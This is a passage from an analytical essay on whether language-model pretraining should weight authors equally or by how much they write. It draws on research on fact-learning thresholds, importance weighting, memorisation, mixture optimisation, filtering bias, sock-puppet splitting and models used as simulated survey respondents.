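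Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack. Its capacity is limited, so training allocates each unit where it reduces the loss most. Learning a rare fact reduces the loss very little, so the capacity goes to patterns in the web text instead. The theory predicts that a model doesn't learn facts that appear below a minimum frequency, and that this minimum falls as the model grows. In a test with biographies of varying frequency, the minimum fell roughly in inverse proportion to the 1.15th power of model size, so a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer.

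To apply this to authors, suppose a corpus has 10 people who wrote 10,000 documents each and 1,000 who wrote 10 each. Equal weighting raises the weight of the less prolific authors' documents about elevenfold, which could lift some of their facts over the threshold. It also cuts the ten prolific authors' share from 91% to 1%. A fact that appears only in their work becomes about 92 times rarer, and if the same power law held, a model would need about 50 times as many parameters to learn it. How much that matters depends on who the ten authors are.

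If a very large number of authors each get an equal share of the training text, each share might be too small for the model to learn what only that author knows. Gu and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained the 410-million-parameter model on web text mixed with all 1.28 million biographies, and it learned almost nothing about anyone. When they discarded nearly half of the biographies and gave the freed space to the rest, accuracy over the full set rose to about 40%. When they kept slightly more, 62.5%, it was near zero again.

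These results are better evidence about lost knowledge than about lost viewpoints. The experiment tested isolated facts, plus a small arithmetic task on which the researchers saw the same jump. The rest of the corpus doesn't help a model guess an invented person's birthday, but an opinion that thousands of people hold recurs across their texts, so its total frequency can be high even when each person's share is tiny. Gu and colleagues also expect the jumps to be less visible in real sources, which mix facts that are easy and hard to learn.

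### Weights that fade

Everything so far assumes that the weights have an effect, which a 2019 experiment gave some reason to doubt. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2019) describes networks trained to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, with 5,000 of each and the loss on one class multiplied by up to 256. Early in training, the networks predicted the heavily weighted class more often. After a thousand passes over the data, the number of images a network classified as dogs had no clear relation to the weights. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, slightly more than the 78% agreement among models that differed only in their random starting points.

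This happens because weights matter only through trade-offs, and a network large enough to classify every training image correctly has no trade-off to make between cats and dogs. Penalising large parameters, which stops the network from fitting the data so confidently, restored part of the effect.

Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the main experiment on a smaller scale. After about 230 passes through the training data, the networks labelled half of the test images dogs, whatever the weighting. Vo also trained two models on points arranged in interlocking crescents, which a straight line cannot separate. A model that could draw only straight lines kept favouring the class with the higher weight. A small network that could draw curves separated the crescents perfectly, and in the end the weights made no difference to it.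 This is a small study by one author, but it agrees with the theory in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021). That paper proved that, for linear classifiers, weights affect only the speed of training when the data is separable, but determine the solution on the part of the data that no line can separate.

Language modelling is mostly like the straight line and the crescents. The same phrase precedes "coffee" in one document and "tea" in another, so no parameters can give both a probability of one, and the loss cannot fall close to zero. Training also stops long before a thousandth pass, since large-scale pretraining usually processes each text once, according to *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*. For both reasons, author weights should keep their effect in pretraining. The multilingual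 experiments are consistent with this, since changing α changed mT5's accuracy. The exception is text that training repeats many times, because a network may learn to predict it almost perfectly. Under equal weighting, the repeated text comes from people who wrote little.

### Fewer effective documents

Weighting also reduces how much information a corpus provides. The survey statistician Leslie Kish had a formula for this. If document i has weight wᵢ, the weighted sample gives an average about as precise as an unweighted sample of

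n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

documents. With equal weights on all documents, this is just the number of documents. In the corpus of 10 prolific authors and 1,000 others, there are 110,000. Under equal author weighting, a prolific author's document has weight 1/10,000 and anyone else's has weight 1/10. The weights add up to 1,010 and their squares to about 100, so

n_eff = 1,010² / 100 ≈ 10,200

If each author counts equally, the developer's 110,000 documents give the statistical benefit of slightly more than 10,000, the number the short authors wrote. Milder rules lose less of the benefit. With α at 0.7, for example, the effective number of documents is about 44,000.

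The same quantity determines how noisy training is. Li and colleagues calculate the variance of the training steps under loss weights as Σ pᵢ²/πᵢ, where πᵢ is a source's share of the raw text and pᵢ is its share after weighting. In this corpus the sum is 110,000/10,200, or 10.8. Li and colleagues also prove that the extra variance from using loss weights instead of resampling grows as the target shares become more even.

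Kish's formula treats documents as independent, and 10,000 documents by one person are not. They contain plenty of evidence about English grammar but only one person's opinions. If the aim is to estimate what the average author thinks, equal weighting is the obvious choice, because weighting by volume gives a very precise estimate of a different quantity, an average dominated by ten people. The number of authors, 1,010, then limits precision more than the number of their documents does. Equal weighting does waste evidence about what authors have in common, such as syntax, spelling and widely known facts, and a language model has to learn an enormous amount of that.

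### Repetition and memorisation

If the developer resamples instead of weighting the loss, the same shortage causes repetition. With a training budget of 110,000 documents, equal weighting fills 99% of the budget with the short authors' 10,000 documents, so the model trains on each about 11 times. It trains on only about 1% of what the prolific authors wrote.

*Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) cites Muennighoff and colleagues' finding that up to about four repetitions of a dataset are as useful as new text, and that further ones help less and less. The researchers mixed a small set of good Wikipedia articles with a large web crawl. As they lengthened training, the best share for the Wikipedia articles fell, because a fixed share meant more repeats. This makes small pilot runs misleading. For a model of 1.17 billion parameters, a pilot with one sixteenth of the final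 training text missed the best web-crawl share by 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.10 when they also shrank the datasets so that the pilot repeated the Wikipedia articles as often as the full run would. A small trial of equal author weighting on a full-sized corpus would have too few repeats of text by authors who wrote little, which could make the rule look better than it is.

Repetition would be far worse in a real corpus. If 100 million authors shared a training budget of 10 trillion tokens equally, each would get 100,000 tokens. The model would then train 1,000 times on the text of someone who wrote only 100 tokens.

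Li and colleagues suggest limiting the damage in multilingual training with a method they call Cooldown. The developer samples small languages heavily in the first half of training and in proportion to volume in the second. Compared with proportional sampling throughout, this improved translation from English into the smallest languages by 3.1 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, and lowered scores for the largest by 0.2. If the method were applied to authors, the second half of training would weight them by volume, and the model's default answers might well end up the same as if authors had never counted equally.

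Repetition is also a privacy risk. A model can predict a common phrase by learning how people write, but it can predict a rare string, such as a phone number in a single forum post, only by storing it. Storing a string that appears once among trillions of tokens barely improves the model's predictions during training, but the benefit grows with each repetition. In Gu and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies, the models could give a named person's birth date, home town and employer once the biographies were frequent enough. The experiments did not test for word-for-word copying or use private data, but the models recalled the kinds of personal details that people leave in short posts.

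Equal weighting would most expose the people who wrote least. Many are private individuals who once asked a question about an illness or a divorce, and their posts would become some of the most repeated text in the corpus. McMahan and colleagues equalised users to protect them, but they did it by discarding text, so nobody's posts gained weight through repetition. Equal weights minimise the largest share that any one person has in training. For someone with a hundred tokens, however, that share is concentrated in very few words, and the model trains on each one far more than it would under volume weighting.

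### Equal weight and equal quality

Someone who wants fairness between authors may care less about their weights than about how well the model predicts each author's text. Equal author weighting minimises the average of the authors' losses, (1/A) Σ Lₐ. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, with each author as a group, minimises the largest of those losses, max Lₐ. It adjusts the weights during training, giving more to whichever authors currently have the highest loss.

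Suppose a small model must again give one probability of "yes" for everybody. Group A answers yes 80% of the time, and this time group B answers yes 50% of the time. Equal weighting gives 0.65, where the loss is 0.55 nats on A's answers and 0.74 on B's. Group DRO minimizes only the larger loss, so it lowers the probability to 0.50, where the loss is 0.69 for both. This gives all the weight to B, whose answers are coin flips that no model could predict well.

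Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed group DRO for image and text classifiers. One of their datasets had 4,795 photographs of birds, of which only 56 showed waterbirds against a background of land. Standard training reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst group. With a strong penalty on large parameters, group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group to 84.6%, while average accuracy fell to 96.6%. Without this kind of restraint, group DRO gained nothing on a dataset of celebrity faces, for the same reason that the effect of Byrd and Lipton's weights faded. Once a network fits every training example, its training loss is close to zero on every group, so there is no worst group left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues note that generative models, which include language models, cannot reach zero training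 loss.

*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) chooses pretraining mixtures by adapting group DRO so that unpredictable text doesn't dominate them. The method first trains a small reference model, then a second small model that shifts weight towards domains where its loss most exceeds the reference model's. Text that is hard for both models gets no extra weight. The method averages the weights over the second run and uses them to train a much larger model. On the Pile, a public corpus with 22 domains, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 6.5 percentage points more test questions correctly than one trained with the corpus's default weights.

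The resulting weights were far from an even split, which would give each domain 4.5%. DoReMi raised one collection of web pages from 11% to 61% and cut PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical papers, from 10.7% to 0.5%. Predictions still improved in all 22 domains, including those that lost weight. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable text needs few examples, that very unpredictable text gains little from more, and that training on moderately predictable text helps the model predict the other two kinds. If that is right, a model can get better at predicting an author's writing even when that author's share of the training text shrinks.

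Giving each domain a fixed, equal share of the training text is still competitive, and Chen and colleagues count it among the strong baselines in their survey. Its results vary across comparisons. In *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026), equal shares gave a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) of 4.13 on one corpus. DoReMi reached 3.30, but two other methods for optimising the mixture did worse than equal shares, at about 4.5. In *Aioli*, Chen (2024) found that no existing method consistently beat stratified sampling, which fixes each group's share in advance.

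All of this work is about large domains. If the groups were authors, the worst-off would often be people whose text shouldn't get more weight, such as a spammer who posts random characters. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes this sensitivity to outliers as a known weakness of the approach, and mentions a variant that discards some of the examples with the highest loss. DoReMi would avoid giving the random characters more weight, because it measures the gap between a model's loss and a reference model's, and neither model can predict them. But the gap for an author who wrote a hundred tokens would be based on only a hundred predictions, and with millions of such authors, the largest gaps would often be due to chance.

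## What the volume of a person's writing measures

Volume weighting requires no theory about prolific authors, but its defenders could still claim that volume is informative, because people who write a great deal about a subject often know it well or care about it more than most. If so, equal author weighting discards useful information. For questions of fact, we can assess this claim using a theorem about how much each person's judgement should count.

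### The best weights for judges of a fact

Suppose a group has to decide whether a statement is true, with even chances beforehand, and person i judges independently and is right with probability pᵢ. In *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), Nitzan and Paroush proved that the group is most likely to be right if it holds a weighted vote in which each person's weight is

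wᵢ = log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. Someone who is right 90% of the time is nine times as likely to say "true" when a statement is true as when it is false, so their "true" multiplies the odds that the statement is true by 9. A "true" from someone who is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds by 1.5. If the judges are independent, these factors multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is why a weighted vote works. Since log 9 is about 5.4 times log 1.5, the first person should count about 5.4 times as much as the second. Someone who is right half the time gets no weight, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight because their "true" is evidence for "false".

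*Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) gives the example of five people, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60%. A simple majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the two best judges alone. With optimal weights, the group is right 92.7% of the time. Under these weights, the two best judges decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't.

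So equal weights are wrong for facts if one knows that some people are more reliable. Weighting people by word count is no better, because word counts vary far more than the correct weights do. A person who is right 99.9% of the time should count about 17 times as much as one who is right 60% of the time. If someone who wrote a hundred words is right 60% of the time, someone who wrote a million should get 10,000 times the weight only if her chance of error is one in a number with more than 1,700 digits. Even if people who wrote more were always more reliable, a developer would have to shrink the differences in word count a lot, for example by raising each count to a power α. If the million-word author is right 99.9% of the time, an α of about 0.3 gives the correct ratio.

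### A thousand posts by one person

The theorem assumes independent judgements, but one person's posts are not independent of each other. Someone who believes a false rumour and posts it a thousand times has made one mistake, but volume weighting treats it as a thousand separate judgements. If posts were votes, a person who is right 60% of the time and posts a thousand times would outvote 999 people who are right 90% of the time and post once each.

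Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping people whose judgements are correlated into blocs, working out how reliable each bloc is, and applying the logarithmic weights to the blocs. One author's posts form an obvious bloc. But people who copy each other also belong in one bloc, and equal author weighting would count each of them separately.

Survey statisticians have a similar rule for estimating an average. Suppose that any two posts by the same author have a correlation of ρ on whatever the developer wants to measure. An author with n posts then provides as much information about the average author as

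n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent posts, and this is also the weight that makes the estimate most precise.

| Correlation between an author's posts | Weight with 1 post | Weight with 10 posts | Weight with 1,000 posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Authors should be weighted by volume if the correlation is 0 and equally if it is 1. For values in between, an author's weight should rise with volume at first and then nearly level off, much as it does under the cap in McMahan and colleagues' general formula. The correlation is presumably close to 1 for a person's opinions and much lower for their grammar. A model learns both from the same text during pretraining, so no single set of author weights is best for everything it learns.

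### Whether prolific authors know more

On factual questions, volume would still deserve some weight if prolific authors were more reliable. On Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, some of the busiest users specialise in easy ones. *QDEE* (2018), which estimates question difficulty and user expertise, calls users who do this to gain reputation points "sparrows" and those who prefer hard questions "owls". Only 3% to 10% of users in its experiments were owls, and weighting users by their number of answers would give more weight to the sparrows.

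*QDEE* also compares ways of choosing whom to ask when a new question arrives. Ranking people by reputation or expertise alone was largely ineffective, and considering how active they were almost always helped. Activity may have helped mainly because an expert who rarely visits the site is unlikely to reply.

Other researchers who study prolific contributors measure expertise separately from volume. *The Wisdom of the Few?* (2015) is about "supertaggers", the heaviest users of sites where people label items with keywords. One measure it uses is an existing spam-resistant score, which is higher on a topic for users who tag items that expert users have also tagged, and for those who tag them before others do. A developer could adapt this to web authors, for example by checking whether reliable sites link to them, but that would be a third weighting rule and wouldn't support either of the other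 two.

Expertise is also specific to a subject. Equal author weighting spreads one share over everything a person writes, so a cardiologist who mostly posts about football would count for much less on heart failure than a crank who writes only about heart failure.

### What people find worth mentioning

Volume may instead show what people pay attention to. It is a poor measure of how common things are. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "hugged" 610,000 times and "exhaled" 169,000 times. People mentioned their eyes about 390 times as often as their spleens. Plane crashes got more than twice as many mentions as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006.

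Gordon and Van Durme call this discrepancy reporting bias. People leave out what their readers already know, such as the fact that they exhaled, and write about what they find interesting or important. Weighting authors equally would hardly correct this bias, because reweighting can change a model only where authors differ, and almost all of them write this way.

Repetition is also weak evidence that a claim is true. Gordon and Van Durme describe a test of KNEXT, a program that extracts general claims about the world from text. Human judges found claims more acceptable if KNEXT had extracted them more than once, but further repetition made almost no difference. Gordon and Van Durme suggest counting distinct references instead, since text such as song lyrics appears word for word on many pages. They also point out that the frequencies in text are sometimes the right ones to learn. A program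 that analyses grammar should use how often "cat" is the subject of "meow" in text, not how often cats actually meow. The same applies to a language model during pretraining, because it is trained to predict text.

Making models larger reduces some of the resulting errors. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested language models on the typical colours of objects, which people rarely state unless the colour is unusual. Earlier studies had found that smaller models amplified reporting bias, but in this one, models that were very large for the time, such as GPT-3, overcame some kinds of it. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) still suggests that one reason models have trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones may be that people often report the unlikely ones.

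Volume is a much better measure of attention. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, searched the 7.4 trillion tokens of training text behind OLMo, a family of open models, and counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products. These counts had an average rank correlation of 0.76 with views of each subject's Wikipedia page. They also ranked the subjects by repeatedly asking the models which of two was more popular. The ranking from the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters, had a correlation of 0.80 with the mention counts.

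Part of that agreement comes from the choice of subjects. For each type, Mozafari and colleagues took the 200 with the most mentions and the 200 with the fewest from a random sample, which tends to raise the overall correlation. The correlation between mentions and the larger model's ranking was 0.51 among the most-mentioned subjects alone and 0.31 among the least-mentioned. They conclude that the models' judgements follow mentions more closely than page views, but they report how each of these judgements correlates with mentions and not with page views, so the comparison remains open. The finding is also correlational, and the models had gone through post-training. It is consistent with *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025), which links how often names appear in OLMo's training text to unequal treatment of facts that should be equivalent.

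A mention count doesn't show how many people wrote the mentions. A band with 10,000 mentions may have 10,000 listeners who each mentioned it once or one fan who mentioned it 10,000 times. Weighting authors equally would distinguish these cases, because the one fan could never receive more than one author's share of the training text. This is an advantage over weighting by volume if a developer wants a model to know what many people find important.

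### People who post the most

Heavy posting can also reflect persistence. *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) followed 664,391 registered US voters on Twitter from August to November 2020. A group of 2,107 people (0.3%) posted 80% of the panel's links to fake news sites, which look like news outlets but lack their editorial standards. These "supersharers" posted an average of 15.9 links to political news a day, compared with 0.3 for the whole panel.

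Supersharers seem mostly to have been people posting by hand. By the researchers' upper estimate, about 7% were bots, and supersharers' posting times looked like everyone else's. The clearest difference was that retweets made up 75% of the average supersharer's posts, compared with 33% across the panel, so most of their volume was other people's words. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues leave open whether supersharers did this as activism, to misinform people or unintentionally.

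Heavy posting isn't a reliable sign of bad information either. In the same panel, 11,199 people, or 1.7%, posted 80% of the links to political news from other sources. Even among the supersharers, fewer than one in five political links went to fake news sites. Giving every heavy poster less weight would therefore also affect many people who mostly share ordinary news. On the logarithmic yardstick, people who are usually wrong about a claim should have negative weight on it. Equal author weighting gives them the same positive weight as everyone else, which is better than weighting by volume but still too much.

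The concentration extends beyond one election. Birchtree's *It's just a slice* quotes the psychologist Jay Van Bavel, who says that 10% of users produce roughly 97% of political tweets. The University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026) puts the figure for political content online at over 90%. Readers easily mistake this volume for a large number of people. In a study of Reddit that ScienceBlog describes, 3% of accounts had posted toxic material, and those accounts produced about a third of all content on the site. Participants guessed the amount of content fairly well, at 38%, but thought that 38% of accounts were responsible.

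How much people post also varies with who they think is reading. *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media* (2025) compared Twitter users by how far they believed their followers shared their politics. Users who saw their followers as least like-minded were predicted to share news from real outlets that favoured their own side about 8 times, compared with about 48 times for those who saw their followers as most like-minded. This is an association, but if it is even partly causal, two people with the same convictions can share different amounts because of their audiences.

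People who keep writing about an issue don't necessarily have more at stake in it. A tenant facing eviction may write nothing about housing policy, while a property company's copywriter produces a page a day. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's proposal to weight votes by stakes therefore doesn't clearly support giving persistent writers more weight. Many people never post at all. Iyer (2025), in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, reports on a preprint in which Lisa Oswald and colleagues compare active posters to the tip of an iceberg. Weighting authors equally would even out the influence of people who post but give no weight to those who don't.

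### Weight according to sources

Wikipedia faces the same problem in its articles, and its rule resembles neither of the two. Its neutrality policy tells editors to give each significant viewpoint "due weight", in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, regardless of how many editors or members of the public hold it. A belief that millions of people share may get one sentence or none in an article on a scientific subject.

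The due weight rule assigns author weights in two steps. Editors first decide which sources are reliable on the subject, which gives most authors a weight of zero. They then weigh each view by its prominence in the remaining sources, which is closer to weighting authors by volume than to counting them equally. For facts, the rule is a rough version of the competence weights, with a threshold instead of a logarithm. Editors judge reliability subject by subject, so a cardiology journal counts in an article on heart failure but not in one on football. On questions of value, the rule is harder to defend as a way to find the right answer, because it is unclear what would make one source more reliable than another. For those questions, it describes the published debate, including its bias towards people who can get published.

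Editors can argue about individual sources on an article's discussion page, but developers who process billions of pages have to use automatic filters, pretraining's closest equivalent to a judgement about sources.

### Filters and duplicates as weights

If a fraction sₐ of author a's tokens survives filtering, the author's weight under the usual training loss is

nₐsₐ / Σ n_b s_b

where the sum runs over all authors b. Developers who filter have therefore already replaced raw volume with another set of weights, whether or not they think of it that way.

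In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) measured whom these weights favour. They collected 10.3 million websites whose creators say who they are on an "about" page, and took one other page at random from each site. They then applied ten filters like those that developers of models such as GPT-3 had used. Some are classifiers that score a page by its resemblance to a reference collection. Others detect English text or apply simple rules about length, repetition and symbols.

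The classifiers mostly responded to topic. One of them gives higher scores to pages that resemble those Reddit users link to. When Lucy and colleagues kept only the top tenth of pages by this score, 43% of game developers' pages remained. When they removed only the bottom tenth, 31% of home inspectors' pages were removed. A home inspector probably knows more about damp than a game developer, so the score is a poor measure of expertise. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations also had somewhat lower scores. Lucy and colleagues cite an earlier study of school newspapers, which found that GPT-3's filter tended to give higher scores to text from wealthier, more educated and urban areas.

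The filters generally kept a larger share of individuals' pages than of organisations', although Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organisations can pay for editing. The rules developed for Gopher, an earlier language model, removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. The difference between topics was larger. The same rules removed 19% of pages from sites about law and 47% from sites about women's fashion, so a legal page was about one and a half times as likely to be kept. Some English detectors also did badly on pages from Asia, partly because they treat each page as having only one language. One detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter alone, but developers combine several, so the weights in a finished corpus could be more or less uneven.

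Removing duplicates also changes authors' weights. If 300 newspapers print the same agency report, it counts 300 times before deduplication and once after, which is consistent with Gordon and Van Durme's suggestion to count distinct references. Deduplicating Twitter would remove most of what supersharers post, because most of it is retweets. Deduplication therefore corrects some of the worst effects of volume without identifying authors, but it doesn't help with a person who makes the same point in new words every day.

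Giving every author the same total weight can cancel the effect of a filter, because an author's weight falls only if the filter removes all of that author's pages. Suppose a spammer has 10,000 pages in a web crawl and a filter removes all but ten. The spammer's weight falls by a factor of a thousand under volume weighting, but under equal author weighting the ten remaining pages together get a full author's share, just as the 10,000 would have.

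### What counts as one author

Equal author weighting also assumes that a corpus consists of texts by identifiable people. Lucy and colleagues used a classifier that labelled 7.7 million of their websites as belonging to organisations and 2.6 million as belonging to individuals. A company's site may be the work of several employees, an agency and a lawyer, none of whom is expressing their own views. Counting each organisation as an author would give organisations three quarters of the weight on these websites. If only people count, the developer has to find out who wrote each page or leave most of the sites out.

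Other cases force similar choices:

- **Joint work.** An encyclopedia article may have hundreds of editors. If the whole encyclopedia counts as one author, it has the same weight as one person's blog. If every editor counts separately, somebody has to divide up the sentences.
- **Anonymous pages.** A developer could treat all anonymous text as the work of one author, which would nearly eliminate it. Treating each page as a separate author would reward anonymity, since someone with 500 unsigned pages would get 500 shares and someone who signed them would get one.
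- **Syndicated text.** If newspapers count as authors and 300 of them fill half their pages with agency reports, the agency's text gets the weight of 150 authors. If the agency counts as the author, it gets the weight of one.

None of these choices has an obviously correct answer, and each can change an author's weight by a factor of hundreds. A developer who wanted to treat people equally would have to decide, page by page and with very little information, whom to count as a person.

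### Several names and machine-written pages

Some authors would also try to exploit the rule by writing under several names. How much they gain depends on the exponent α. Suppose a writer divides n tokens evenly among k names. Each name has a weight of (n/k)^α before normalisation, so together they have

k · (n/k)^α = k^(1−α) · n^α

Splitting the text therefore multiplies the writer's weight by k^(1−α). Writing k times as much under one name multiplies it by k^α. The table gives both factors for k = 10 and the result of doing both, assuming the writer's share of the whole corpus remains small.

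| α | Same text, ten names | Ten times the text, one name | Ten times the text, ten names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

With an exponent α between 0 and 1, a writer can gain weight by adding names or text. A writer who produces ten times the text under ten names gets ten times the weight whatever α is, so changing α doesn't protect against someone who can easily do both.

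Language models let people produce a lot of text with little effort. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) estimates that 10% of English-language web pages in a July 2026 crawl show significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the figure was 35%. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and these may not be typical. The AI detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT existed, which Pew treats as probable errors. The estimate includes pages that people wrote and a model then edited, so it doesn't mean that a tenth of the web has no human author.

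It is hard to say who the author of a machine-written page is. If the model is the author, equal weighting gives a single share to all the pages it wrote for millions of people. If each website's owner is the author, anyone can gain another share by registering another site and filling it with generated text. Filtering by source could help, because machine-written pages are more common on some domains than others. In January 2026, Pew's detector flagged 9.4% of pages on .com domains and about 1% of those on .edu and .gov domains.

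Counting people properly requires a register of them. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues could attribute most of the fake news in their panel to 2,107 people because they had matched Twitter accounts to voter records, which they could do only for some registered American voters. No similar register exists for people who write web pages, and creating one would mean identifying the people behind millions of pseudonyms, many of whom have good reasons for using them.

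## When a model's predictions stand in for public opinion

The missing register matters less when the task is to predict a population. A pollster who wants to know what share of adults support the death penalty can get the number of adults from a census, and counts each adult once, however much they have written about it. The question requires this even if the pollster has no interest in political equality. Equal weight per person therefore does suit a predictor when it predicts a population of people. Researchers and companies now use language models for this too, having them answer questionnaires in place of human respondents.

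### Simulated surveys

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced a method they called silicon sampling. They wrote a short first-person backstory for each of thousands of real participants in US surveys, giving details such as race, sex, age, income and party. GPT-3, a base model at the time, then continued the text by predicting that person's answer to a survey question.

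Their reason for using real people's backstories bears directly on author weights. Let V be a vote and B a backstory. The model's overall prediction is

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B)

where the sum runs over all backstories. Left to itself, the model takes both factors from its training text, and Argyle and colleagues point out that internet users are not representative of most populations that social scientists study. So they discard the model's P(B) and draw backstories from the American National Election Studies, a nationally representative survey. Only P(V | B), how a person of a given kind votes, still comes from the model.

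Early results were encouraging. In one test, GPT-3 and human participants each listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. Evaluators who didn't know the source thought a human had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) reports tetrachoric correlations (a measure of agreement between yes-or-no variables) of 0.90 to 0.94 between simulated and real respondents' survey answers. US politics is a favourable case, though, because a person's party predicts so many of their other answers.

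### Predicting each group and averaging

Survey researchers were already correcting human samples in much the same way. Post-stratification divides the population into cells, such as women in their thirties with a degree, estimates the answer in each cell, and averages the estimates by the cells' shares of the population:

θ = Σ π_c · y_c

Here y_c is the estimate for cell c and π_c is that cell's share in the census. When a survey has few respondents in some cells, a statistical model can predict y_c from the whole survey. This combination is called multilevel regression with post-stratification, and *Bounding MrP* (2026) describes it as the standard approach in political science to estimating opinion in states and smaller areas. Others have applied it to much less representative material, including tweets in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling* (2023).

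In the earlier example, 80% of group A and 20% of group B answered yes. If the groups are equally large, post-stratification gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50, whether A wrote 90% of the corpus or 10%. Equal author weighting also gave 0.50, but only because the groups had the same number of authors. If A instead makes up 30% of the population, post-stratification with the new shares gives the right answer, 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, while equal author weighting still gives 0.50. A pollster can also reuse the group predictions for a different state or for next year's electorate, but a developer who reweights a corpus has to retrain the model.

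Simulated surveys already use this method. In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026), GPT-4o answers as a fixed set of invented consumers, divided into cells by residence, age, income and race. Because population weights later restore the right proportions, the set can include extra members of rare groups to make estimates for those groups more precise.

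This depends on the model predicting each group well. An error in one group's prediction shifts the average in proportion to that group's share. If the model had too little of group B's text to learn from and predicted a yes-rate of 0.35 for that group, the estimate for two equal groups would be 0.575. The corpus shares then matter again, because they affect how well the model predicts each group.

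### How well models predict people

The best-known test of whose opinions a model matches is OpinionQA, by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys, with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it. The researchers read off the probability that a model gives to each answer and score a question with N answers as

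1 − W / (N − 1)

where W is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps along the answer scale that probability must move to turn the model's distribution into the human one. If everybody answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale and the model puts all its probability on the next answer, W is 1 and the score is 0.67.

On most topics, the nine models tested agreed with the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. OpenAI's base model davinci matched very conservative and very liberal Americans almost equally, with scores of 0.772 and 0.768. A later model trained on human feedback, text-davinci-003, scored lower with both groups, at 0.661 for very conservative Americans and 0.711 for very liberal ones. All nine models were a poor match for people aged 65 and over, widowed people and Mormons. Prompting a model to answer as a member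 of a group usually improved the match modestly but closed none of these gaps.

The scores make the models look more accurate than they are. If people's answers split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, a uniform guess of 25% for each answer scores 0.83, more than either model above. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving a uniform guess a score of 0 and a perfect prediction 100. It measures error by total variation distance, the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Across 20 datasets from surveys and experiments, the best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. Larger models did better, so newer ones may have passed 40.8, but giving models more time to reason didn't help.

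The best base model in this comparison scored only 15.9. Part of the difference may come from how Hu and colleagues asked. They had post-trained models state percentages, but took base models' answers from next-token probabilities. Base models are also awkward to survey, and *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reports that they gave many more invalid answers than instruction-tuned ones. When Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their own post-trained versions, post-training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agree. The benefit shrank as people's answers became more divided, disappeared at a normalised entropy of about 0.8 (roughly a three-to-one split on a yes-or-no question), and became a loss beyond that. Many political questions are more evenly divided than that, so a base model may be the better guide to public opinion on those.

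The opinions of specific groups are harder to predict than those of the public as a whole, which is a problem for post-stratification. Asking about people with a given level of religious practice reduced scores by 9.9 points on average, compared with 5.0 for political affiliation or ideology and 1.2 for gender. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ most, so the losses are probably smaller on other questions, but the questions they chose are also the ones for which group shares matter.

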